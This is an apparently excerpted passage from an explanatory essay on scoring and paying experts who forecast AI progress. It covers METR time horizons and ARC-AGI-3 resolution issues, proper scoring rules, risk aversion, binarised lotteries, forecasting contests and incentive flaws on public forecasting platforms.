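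| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | First expert's penalty, in hours | Second expert's penalty, in hours | First expert's penalty, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 8 | 103 | 0.7 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 74 | 45 | 2.8 |
| Success | Over 270 hours | At least 372 | At least 205 | At least 5.7 |

The first expert wins easily under one treatment and loses under the other two. Measuring errors in doublings makes the penalties less extreme but doesn't determine which row applies. If the question doesn't specify how to treat cheating, the experts also have to guess what METR or the organiser will decide, and their answers will mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about that decision. Proper scoring still rewards them for reporting this mixture honestly, although the mixture isn't what the organiser wanted to know.

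Published figures can also change after the event. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had made these curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The corrected figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes. A question asking whether that model would reach 12 hours would have resolved as "no" by one minute, and an expert who had said 90% would have had a logarithmic penalty of 2.30, compared with 0.11 if it had resolved as "yes". The estimate would have been 7 hours and 11 minutes if METR had used only its private tasks, which it called a reasonable alternative.

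The tasks used to measure time horizons also change. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and noted that the trend in time horizons was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the choice of *harness* matters about as much. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is used for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. An expert who had given 40, 55 and 75 as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles would receive a total quantile penalty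 of about 7 for the first score and 51 for the second. Even with the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers asked for. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that two changes to the memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

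ARC Prize publishes both kinds of result with labels, which is useful to readers, but a forecasting question has to name one of them. It should also fix the set of games, the reasoning setting and any limit on spending. For METR's measure, a workable question might read as follows:

"What is the highest 50% time horizon that METR will have published by 31 March 2027 for any model released in 2026, using the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and counting cheating as failure? Corrections count only if they are published by that date. Any figure above 16 hours counts as 'over 16 hours', and so does a statement by METR that a model is beyond the range of its tasks."

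The last sentence is there because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Replacing every number above 16 with 16, in both the forecasts and the outcome, keeps the quantile score proper, just as a fixed scoring date does for arrival dates. The first expert's quartiles become 8, 16 and 16, and the penalty is 4.35 for a result of 11.3 hours and 2 for any result above 16. The expert has no incentive to distinguish 16 hours from 30, but METR couldn't have measured that difference reliably with its current tasks.

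The question should also say when forecasts close. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 that asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. This horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have known far more than those who answered in April.

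METR sometimes skips models, and in the spring of 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published time horizon. Cancelling a question when no figure appears is safe only if the omission is unrelated to the model's ability. If METR is less likely to publish results for models that exceed the range of its tasks, cancelling would tend to remove the highest outcomes, and experts who expected them would score best by reporting lower quantiles than they believe. An organiser could name a second source in advance, or make "no figure published" one of the possible answers and ask for its probability.

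## From scores to payments

Once a question has resolved, an organiser can convert each expert's penalty into a payment. Suppose the payment for the AI incident question is $1,000 × (1 − Brier penalty). An expert who believes 3% and reports it receives $999.10 if the year passes without an incident and $59.10 if there is one. Given that belief, the expected payment is $970.90, and any other report would lower it. But strict propriety guarantees only that honest reporting maximises the expected payment, and experts may also care about the risk of receiving just $59, the time the work takes and what colleagues will think of their forecasts.

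### Risk-averse experts

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a *utility function*, which gives the value a person places on each amount of money. If the function is concave, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, and the person is *risk-averse*. Such a person prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. The square root is a simple example. An expert with this utility function and no other money gets an expected utility of

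0.97 × √999.10 + 0.03 × √59.10 = 30.89

from reporting 3%. Reporting 7.5% lowers the expected payment by $2.03, but it raises the payment after an incident from $59 to $144. The expected utility rises to 30.95, which is the highest this expert can get.

The same calculation works for any smooth proper rule and any smooth concave utility function *u*. If the expert believes *p*, the best report *q* satisfies

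*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*′(payment if it happens) / *u*′(payment if it doesn't),

where *u*′ is the value of one more dollar. An expert who reports less than 50% under the Brier score will be poorer if the event happens. An extra dollar is worth more in that case, so the last fraction is above 1 and the best report is higher than the belief. Above 50% the effect reverses. The table applies the formula to the square-root expert and to one who has the same utility function but also has $50,000 in savings.

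| Belief | Best report, no other money | Best report, $50,000 in savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 1.01% |
| 3% | 7.5% | 3.03% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 10.07% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 73.7% | 79.9% |

In theory, a well-off expert has little reason to distort a forecast when $1,000 is at stake. But in experiments, people paid according to the Brier score tended to report probabilities too close to 50%. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) reports that economists eventually took this as evidence of risk aversion.

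Under the Brier score, a risk-averse expert would shift the forecast towards 50%, because at 50% the payment is the same whatever happens. Under the asymmetric rule with a 1% baseline, the payment is constant at 1% instead, so a risk-averse expert who believes the probability is 3% would lower the forecast towards 1%.

In 2009, Offerman, Sonnemans, van de Kuilen and Wakker proposed a way to measure the distortion and correct for it. The organiser first pays each person by the Brier score for reports on events with known probabilities, such as rolls of dice. The results give a curve of what the person reports at each probability. The organiser then uses the curve to work back from the person's other forecasts to the probabilities behind them. If the square-root expert reports 7.5% for a known chance of 3%, a later report of 7.5% on the AI incident is interpreted as a belief of 3%.

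The organiser can use the method without knowing why someone's reports differ from their beliefs. But the method works only if the person treats a forecast about AI like a bet on dice, and it takes time that busy experts may not want to give. It also can't help with people who say 50% to almost everything, because many different beliefs then lead to the same report.

### Paying with a chance of a prize

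Another remedy is to change the payment so that risk attitudes no longer matter. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, let the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. With the Brier score, the *binarised rule* has four steps:

1. The expert reports a probability.
2. The question resolves, which fixes the Brier penalty.
3. The organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
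4. The expert wins the prize if the penalty is below the random number.

The chance of winning is therefore 1 minus the penalty. An expert who reports 3% has a 99.91% chance of the prize if there is no incident and a 5.91% chance if there is one. Let *W* be the overall chance of winning, as the expert sees it. The expected utility is

*u*(no prize) + *W* × [*u*(prize) − *u*(no prize)].

The bracket is positive for anyone who wants the prize, and it doesn't depend on the report. Every such expert therefore wants to maximize *W*, which means minimizing the expected penalty by reporting honestly. This holds even for risk-averse experts, because there are only two possible payments and no middle amount to prefer. For an expert who believes the probability is 3%, reporting 3% gives a 97.09% chance of winning, while reporting 7.5% gives 96.89%.

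In an earlier version of the paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), Hossain and Okui trace the idea of paying in lottery tickets to Roth and Malouf (1979). They show that the rule also works for some people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they combine probabilities correctly. They also discuss contrary evidence from Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), who reported that paying people in lottery tickets did not make them neutral towards risk and worked much worse than paying in money. But in Hossain and Okui's own experiments, participants reporting a probability came closer to the correct figure under the binarised rule than under the ordinary Brier payment, and those reporting a mean did about equally well under both.

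### An experiment on explaining the incentives

Danz and colleagues tested whether the binarised rule leads people to report honestly in practice. They recruited undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red or a blue urn at random, and participants knew the chance that it had picked the red one, for instance three in ten. They then reported the probability that the urn was red and could win $8 under the binarised rule. The correct answer was on the screen, so the researchers could see who misreported.

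Every participant read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chance of winning for each urn as they moved a slider. Another group saw the same figures and had a calculator that combined them into one overall chance. A third group saw no figures. Danz and colleagues counted a report as false if it differed from the stated chance.

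| Information about the incentives | False reports, all rounds | False reports, chance other than 50% | False reports moved towards 50%, chance other than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each urn | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Knowing the incentives made people less truthful. Of those who saw the chances of winning, 15% reported the correct probability in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who did not see them. In another version, participants learned the chances gradually from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

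The figures show why a false report is tempting. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue. Reporting 70% changes those chances to 91% and 51%. Losing 5 percentage points to gain 15 looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. Some participants described this reasoning in a questionnaire, and one wrote that they mostly stayed near 50% because it gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up.

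Comparing the groups, Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the false reports on chances other than 50% to the task itself, since people made them even without any figures. They attribute about 25% to difficulty in combining the two chances, which the calculator removed, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives, possibly a wish to hedge against the less likely outcome. Participants' risk attitudes, measured separately, did not predict who misreported. When other participants chose among the pairs of chances with no mention of beliefs, most also failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance.

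The distortion can also change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, which had found that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete. They found the same when participants saw no figures about the incentives. When participants saw the figures, the gender gap in stated confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped explain who competed.

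*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards 50%. This supports the statistical analysis but doesn't show that other people would behave the same way.

Students guessing about urns for $8 may behave differently from AI experts forecasting incidents, and the stated chances ranged only from 20% to 80%. But the temptation to overstate the risk is greater for rare events. An expert who believes 3% could report 10% and raise the chance of a prize after an incident from 6% to 19%, while the chance without an incident would fall only from 99.9% to 99%. The overall chance would drop by half a percentage point. A panel that accepted that small drop for a better chance after an incident would report more than three times the risk it believed in.

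The experiment suggests that organisers should tell experts plainly that honesty gives them the best chance, and give the formula only to those who ask. In the group without figures, only one participant in 60 asked for the details. But experts then have to take the organiser's word for it, which a panel that distrusts the organiser may be unwilling to do. An expert who knows the literature can also work out the figures anyway.

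### When the organiser can't collect the penalty

The logarithmic score creates a different problem, because its penalties have no upper limit and experts won't agree to pay unlimited sums. Economists call this constraint *limited liability*. Suppose the organiser pays $1,000 minus $200 times the logarithmic penalty. The payment falls to zero at a penalty of 5, when an expert has given a probability of 0.67% to an event that happens. With any lower forecast, the expert would owe the organiser money.

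Replacing negative payments with zero gives some experts a reason to misreport. An expert who reports 0% now receives $1,000 if there is no incident and nothing if there is one. An expert who believes the probability is 1% would receive $990 on average by reporting 0%, but $988.80 by reporting honestly. Reporting 0% is the best choice for any belief below about 1.8%, even though the floor only changes payments for reports below 0.67%. The organiser therefore cannot distinguish an expert who believes the probability is 1.5% from one who believes the incident is impossible.

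The organiser can keep payments from going below zero by clipping the forecasts, which means scoring any forecast below 0.67% as 0.67% and limiting forecasts close to 100% in the same way. An expert who believes the probability is 1% then does best by reporting 1%. The organiser has to limit the forecast instead of the payment, so that an expert who reports 0% receives less than the full $1,000 if the event doesn't happen.

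A floor on the total payment for many questions is more dangerous. Suppose earlier mistakes have reduced an expert's total to $100, with one question to go. A penalty of 0.5 or more reduces the total to zero, so the expert gets nothing whether they gave the actual outcome a probability of 3% or 50%. The expert therefore does best by reporting 0% for any belief below 50% and 100% for any belief above it, as under absolute error. An organiser can prevent this by setting aside separate money for each question.

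The Brier score on a yes-or-no question avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1. More generally, any bounded proper rule can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). But squared error on an open-ended quantity is unbounded. The binarised rule doesn't help, because a chance of winning can't be negative either. Hossain and Okui's main proof assumes that the penalty never exceeds the largest number the organiser might draw.

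The expert who gave a 40% chance to a time horizon of 10 hours, 35% to 20 hours and 25% to 100 hours has a mean of 36 hours. If errors of 50 hours or more leave no chance of the prize, the expert does best by ignoring the 100-hour outcome and reporting 14.7 hours, the mean of the other two. Hossain and Okui show that under certain conditions the best report approaches the mean as the range of the random draw grows. But a wider range also means that nearly every report wins, which weakens the incentive to get the number right.

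### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pays

Paying experts by a proper score is rare outside laboratories, according to Witkowski and colleagues. Organisers usually prefer a competition, because a single large prize attracts more attention than small payments to everyone and is simpler to pay out. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which produced the arrival dates discussed earlier, combines prizes with flat pay.

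*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that, in its first three surveys, had 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The surveys are roughly monthly, and each has five or six forecasting questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or $166.67 a survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 a survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so the flat payment comes to about $227 an hour. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, so theirs comes to about $56 an hour.

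Accuracy prizes come on top of this. The panel uses a different score for each type of answer:

| Type of answer | Score | Honest report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | Brier score | The expert's probability |
| Quantiles, usually 25%, 50% and 75% | Quantile score | The expert's quantiles |
| Single estimate of a quantity | Squared error | The expert's mean |

The institute resolves questions from published data or commissioned research where it can, and otherwise plans to use the panel's own answers. It also gives prizes for the best written explanations. People and language models judge these by criteria that the institute keeps secret to prevent gaming. Experts who join late can win less, but answering a question never reduces anyone's chance of a prize.

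All three scores are proper, but Murphy and colleagues note in a footnote that the incentive to be truthful might not hold if payments are not linear in accuracy. They give the example of large prizes for top performers, which can encourage more extreme forecasts. The same caution applies to the Social Science Prediction Platform, which offers an extra $300 to forecasters who complete 12 months and finish in the top half for accuracy (*About the Forecasting Panel*). A small improvement in a forecaster's score earns the $300 only if it moves them into the top half.

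How the institute combines scores from different questions could also matter. Murphy and colleagues say they normalise the scores to adjust for difficulty and, on questions about quantities, for differences in scale. They mention recentring by a mean and scaling by a standard deviation. Subtracting the other experts' average score, as Metaculus's Peer score does, doesn't change an expert's incentive to report honestly, but dividing by the standard deviation of the scores on a question can, because that standard deviation depends on the outcome.

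If a large panel is split evenly between forecasts of 1%, 3% and 10% for the AI incident, the standard deviation of its Brier penalties is 0.0045 if there is no incident and 0.073 if there is one. Dividing each penalty by the standard deviation for the outcome that occurs would give a year without an incident about 16 times the weight of a year with one. An expert who believes 3% would then do best to report 0.19%. The paper's wording suggests that the institute adjusts for scale only on questions about quantities, so its yes-or-no questions may not have this problem, but the paper leaves the full specification to later updates. An organiser who needs to adjust for scale can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor before the outcome is known.

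### What flat pay gains and loses

A flat fee gives experts no financial reason to misstate a forecast, whatever their attitude to risk. The organiser can pay it straight away, even for questions about 2040, and doesn't have to explain a formula. But it also gives experts no financial reason to think hard or resist other influences. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work in which proper scoring produced more accurate forecasts than no incentive at all, and Danz and colleagues cite several experiments with similar findings. The students who did best in the urn experiment knew that a prize depended on their accuracy, though they hadn't seen how, so they weren't on flat pay.

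An organiser who pays a flat fee can still check for effort. The panel excluded people who both averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote explanations averaging fewer than ten words. This removed only two experts (0.5%) and 35 members of the public (2.5%). Such checks catch people who barely try, but not those who give the first number that comes to mind and write a fluent paragraph to justify it.

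Replacing the flat fee with linear score payments would add little incentive to report honestly at this budget. An expert answers about 66 questions a year, so $2,000 would come to roughly $30 a question. Under the Brier score, an expert who believes 1% but reports 0.1% would then lose a quarter of a cent on average. Even at $1,000 a question, an expert who believes a rare incident has a 3% chance would lose only 90 cents on average by reporting 0%. For questions about rare incidents, an organiser with a fixed budget would probably get more from paying experts for the time to research their answers than from tying the same money to their scores.

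## Contests, rankings and collusion among experts

An organiser who pays a flat fee may still want to reward accuracy, and the simplest way is a prize for the expert with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the three colleagues who gave 1%, 3% and 10% for the AI incident compete for such a prize. The expert who believes 3% comes second whether or not an incident occurs, so an honest report can't win. A report of 0.9% would win if the year passes without an incident, which this expert thinks is 97% likely. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but minimising the expected penalty no longer gives the expert the best chance of winning.

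Even a perfect forecaster can have to misreport a probability to have any chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by claiming certainty one way or the other, which would give her a 50% chance of winning.

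### When only the best total wins

Suppose an expert and a rival both believe an event has an 80% probability, and the rival reports 80%. If the expert also reports 80%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of the prize. If the expert reports any higher number, the expert has an 80% chance of winning outright, because the expert wins whenever the event happens. Reporting 81% adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty. The rival can reason the same way and go higher still. They stop only when both report 100%, because anyone who reports less would win only if the event doesn't happen.

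In larger groups, some experts do better by backing the unlikely outcome. Suppose 100 experts all believe the AI incident has a 3% probability, and 99 of them report 0%. The last expert has a 1% chance of winning the prize if they also report 0%, but a 3% chance if they report anything higher. The group is in equilibrium when three experts report 100% and 97 report 0%. Everyone then has a 1% chance of winning, and nobody gains by changing their report.

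The average report in this example is still 3%, although no single report is informative. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and co-authors that, in one common model, a simple average of such gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that the best methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports.

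Contests to forecast quantities have the same problem. Suppose three experts think every score from 0 to 100 on a benchmark is equally likely. If all three give the median of 50, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them says 49 instead, that expert wins whenever the result is below 49.5, which is almost half the time.

Adding a payment based on a proper score to a contest prize doesn't restore honest reporting. In Lichtendahl and Winkler's 2007 model, two forecasters report on one event, and each cares about both a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Both typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe, and even a small bonus can have this effect. For example, two experts might each believe that an event is 80% likely and be paid $1,000 × (1 − Brier penalty). If one reports 80%, the other loses 10 cents on average by reporting 81%, but raises the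 chance of winning the bonus from 50% to 80%. Reporting 81% therefore increases that expert's expected pay if the bonus is more than 33 cents.

At least one winner has described doing this deliberately. Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the games in the main US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five and so winning a prize. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the organiser of such a contest gets distorted forecasts, and that contestants spend time studying each other that they could have spent on the question.

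### Longer contests

Honesty may not be the best strategy even in a contest with many questions, although organisers often hope that luck will average out. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated contests of different lengths in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. In a contest with five questions about quantities, a perfect forecaster competed against 30 less accurate rivals. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time by misstating the uncertainty on two questions. Misstating it on just one question brought much less benefit once the contest had about ten questions. But in another simulation, with 30 questions and 100 contestants, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while rivals whose forecasts were slightly off-centre did so about 15% of the time. The rivals' scores were worse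 on average but varied more, which made them more likely to be among the highest.

Contests about rare incidents need to be longer still. With 12 independent questions that each have a 3% probability, there is a 69% chance that no incident happens. In that case, an expert who says 3% every time loses to anyone who says 0% every time.

In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) give what they describe as the first strategic analysis of the lowest-total rule for contests with many questions. They show that the best forecaster can have a reason to misreport no matter how many questions there are. In their example, the true probability of each event is either *p* or 1 − *p*. One expert knows which it is, and the others know nothing and say 50%. The informed expert does better by *hedging*, here by moving every forecast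 halfway towards 50%.

Suppose there are 32 such questions, with true probabilities of 10% or 90%. If the informed expert reports honestly, they win as long as fewer than 30% of the questions turn out the unlikely way. If they report 30% and 70% instead, they win as long as fewer than 40% do. Hedging raises the expert's expected penalty but makes them more likely to win.

The expert gains very little from this large distortion. The honest expert loses about once in 1,200 such contests, and the hedging expert less than once in 100,000. A real forecaster would probably not hedge, especially without knowing how far ahead they were. Public leaderboards show this, and Monroe and colleagues suggest limiting what the leaderboards reveal.

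Weak forecasters have much more to gain by exaggerating. Suppose the informed expert, on a single question of the same kind, says 0% for an event with a 10% probability. An uninformed rival who honestly says 50% wins 10% of the time. If the rival instead picks 0% or 100% at random, their chance rises to 30%.

More encouragingly, Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will both report close to the truth if they are uncertain about each other's forecasts and each expects a fairly even contest. In a long contest, however, the better forecaster usually pulls ahead, so the contest is no longer even. With more than two strong contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, so the incentive to exaggerate probably returns.

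### The event lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't make honesty strictly optimal if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. With a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, each possible report wins for some combinations of outcomes and loses for the rest. There are finitely many sets of winning combinations but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. An expert whose honest report is one of these has no reason to choose it over the others.

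Their solution is to bring in chance. Their *event lottery* for independent events works as follows:

1. Each of the *n* experts reports a probability for every question.
2. When a question resolves, the organiser calculates every expert's Brier penalty.
3. The organiser gives each expert a chance of winning that question's lottery equal to (1 + the others' average penalty − the expert's own penalty) / *n*.
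4. After the last forecast is in, the organiser draws one winner for each question, who receives a point.
5. The expert with the most points wins the prize, and a random draw breaks any tie.

The table shows the chances for the three colleagues on the question about the AI incident.

| Report | Chance of the point, no incident | Chance of the point, incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.5% | 29.8% |
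| 3% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| 10% | 33.0% | 38.4% |

The chances always add up to 100%, because any chance one expert loses through a higher penalty goes to the others. As with Metaculus's Peer score, honest reporting remains optimal when experts are compared with each other, because an expert's report affects only their own penalty. Risk aversion doesn't change this, for the same reason as under the binarised rule.

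Making each expert's chance of winning proportional to their score would not always reward honest reporting, because the organiser would have to divide by the total score, which depends on the outcome. Skill scores have the same problem. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, an expert believes an event has a 50% chance of happening and a rival reports 100%. With proportional chances, the expert would win 71% of the time by reporting 50% and 74% by reporting 80%.

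The event lottery gives experts an incentive to report honestly on several questions only under *belief independence*, which means the expert believes that the outcome of one question and the other experts' reports on it give no information about the outcomes and reports on other questions. This condition is needed because a point matters only if the contest is close. Suppose one fault could cause two of the incidents on the list, and the expert thinks the contest will be close only if that fault occurs. The expert would then give more weight to the case in which both incidents happen, and would report probabilities higher than they believe.

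If the questions are linked, the organiser can average each expert's chances of winning over all the questions and use those averages to draw a single winner. This version rewards honesty however the questions are linked, but with *n* experts, no one can have more than a 2/*n* chance of the prize. In a group of 100, even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time.

The event lottery also gives experts only a weak incentive to report rare risks honestly. In the group of three, an expert who believes 3% and reports 0% lowers their chance of winning the point by 0.03 percentage points. The lottery can't use the unbounded logarithmic score instead, because the chances could become negative. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, no contest that rewards honest reporting can favour experts in order of their accuracy as measured by an unbounded rule. An organiser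 could use a clipped and rescaled logarithmic score instead.

### How many questions a fair contest needs

With enough independent questions, the event lottery almost always picks the most accurate expert, but the number required is very large. Suppose 100 experts answer 100 questions, and one is always right while the other 99 are always wrong. The perfect expert has a 2% chance of winning each point and can expect to win two points in total. Each of the others has an almost 1% chance of winning each point, and at least one of them will probably win four or more points by luck.

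Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many questions guarantee a good winner under different methods. The table applies their formulas to a contest that must have a 95% chance of choosing an expert whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. They measure accuracy by the average squared distance between an expert's beliefs and the true probabilities.

| Method | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
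| Event lottery, original proof | 18 million | 2.3 billion |
| Event lottery, Frongillo and colleagues' proof | 440,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 170,000 | 210,000 |
| Lowest total penalty, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |

These numbers of questions are enough even in the worst case, and fewer may do in practice. But the margin of 0.1 is generous, because an expert whose beliefs are 30 percentage points from the truth on every question would count as good enough. Differences between experts on questions about rare incidents are often below 0.001, and the required number of questions grows with the inverse square of the margin.

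*Multiplicative weights*, in the third row, is a method from machine learning. The organiser draws the winner once, at the end, and gives each expert a chance proportional to

exp(−η × total Brier penalty),

where η is a small positive number. A small η means that no single answer changes an expert's chance by much. Over such small changes, the chance rises almost in a straight line as the penalty falls, so maximising one is nearly the same as minimising the other. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η from the expert's belief is a bad choice, whatever the others report. For the contest in the table, η is 0.0025, so reports should be within one percentage point of beliefs. This would be excellent for most questions, but an expert who believes 0.5% could still report 0%.

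The small η also gives experts nearly equal chances in the draw in a contest of ordinary length. If two experts answer 1,000 questions with average Brier penalties of 0.15 and 0.20, the better expert wins only 53% of the time.

Frongillo and colleagues also assume that experts wouldn't change their beliefs if they saw each other's forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues warn that mechanisms that reward honest reporting under this assumption can fail to do so without it. In their example, which uses a different mechanism, an expert who believes the probability is 80% does best by reporting 84%, because the other experts' forecasts contain information about the outcome and also affect how heavily the mechanism weights the expert's own score.

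The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts and about 66 questions a year, is far too small for any of these guarantees. The organiser of such a panel must choose between a prize awarded almost at random and one that encourages experts to distort their forecasts. If the aim is accurate forecasts rather than a winner, paying each expert separately avoids the problem. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the lowest-total rule still tends to pick a good forecaster in long contests, even when it distorts the forecasts, so it may be acceptable when the organiser only wants to know whom to hire.

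A lottery also can't remove the appeal of a high rank. Sempere and Lawsen point out that experts may care more about their reputation than about the prize, and will still exaggerate if they can publicise a first place. Hiding the winners' names would prevent this, but the organiser might then have to offer more money.

### Scoring on public platforms

Sempere and Lawsen also examined the incentives on several forecasting websites in 2021, including Good Judgment Open, a public site whose top 2% of forecasters could earn the title of superforecaster. The title is a prize for rank, and the site's scoring rule was improper even for forecasters who ignored the title.

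The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the average by the share of the question's life during which they had a forecast in place. This method was flawed because a question's life ended when it resolved, so if a year-long question resolved after two weeks, those two weeks counted as its whole life. Metaculus illustrates the same problem with the example of a worker who might lose their job at a review.

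In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year and can't happen after that. A forecaster who says *q* for two weeks and 0% for the other 50 has an expected penalty of

0.1 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *q*².

This is lowest at a *q* of 74%. The distortion can be larger if the danger period is shorter. For a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they seem to have entered 1 instead of 1% in their formula.)

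The effect occurs even when the risk isn't concentrated at the start. Suppose an expert gives the AI incident a 3% chance over the year, spread evenly across the days. Under this rule, their best forecast is about 17% on the first day and about 7% after a month without an incident, although they then believe the chance is 2.8%.

Sempere and Lawsen found a pattern consistent with this in forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, which were too high at first. They didn't think forecasters were consciously exploiting the rule. People may learn from the scores they receive, or those whose habits suit the rule may come to rank highest.

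The fix is to divide by the question's planned length, as Metaculus already did in 2021. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the flaw. It had raised it during the US government tournament in which its project first competed, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. Its superforecasters' private platform had a proper rule by 2021.

Selective answering is a separate problem that a proper rule doesn't prevent. Suppose a website ranks people by their average Brier score, and a forecaster's average is 0.09. A question with a true probability of 40% has an expected penalty of 0.24 even for somebody who knows that probability exactly, so answering it would probably worsen the forecaster's average. To improve the average, this forecaster should answer only questions with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. People who want a better average would therefore choose lists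 of unlikely AI incidents and avoid difficult questions near 50%.

Comparing each forecaster with the crowd changes which questions are attractive to answer. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, they can beat the crowd only slightly. A good forecaster's average lead is larger than that, so answering the question would lower it. Ranking people by the sum of their leads removes this incentive to skip questions, but it rewards answering as many as possible, even by copying the crowd. An organiser with a small panel can require everyone to answer every question. A large website can fill in the crowd's forecast wherever a forecaster gives none.

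Relative scores also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. In 2021, most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments. The ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus had commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they answered, with a median of 9%. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that not sharing was in their own interest. The organisers of a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress began requiring each participant to post at least three comments, but participants still had a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves.

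Some people may go further and spread false information. In 2017, a firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents. An expert on the polls thought the firm had acted partly to attract attention and partly to move the betting market. Forecasters can also open extra accounts and use them to make bad forecasts, worsening the average that their main account has to beat. In an event lottery, each extra account would give them another chance to win, so the organiser must check identities.

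Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group according to the accuracy of its combined forecast, which gives members a reason to share information. They also propose adding the group's score to each person's own score. The organiser must pay each expert this sum directly, because using it to divide a fixed prize would bring back the rivalry. The organiser then can't know the total cost in advance, which makes the scheme less attractive to funders.

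### Time-weighted scores

Forecasters can also improve their scores by waiting. Many studies average a person's daily Brier scores starting from the day of their first forecast, so someone who joins in the last week of a year-long question avoids the months when the answer was hardest to predict. Some researchers fill the missing days with the average score of the people who forecast on those days. But in *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) note that this still rewards waiting, because the group's forecasts usually improve over time.

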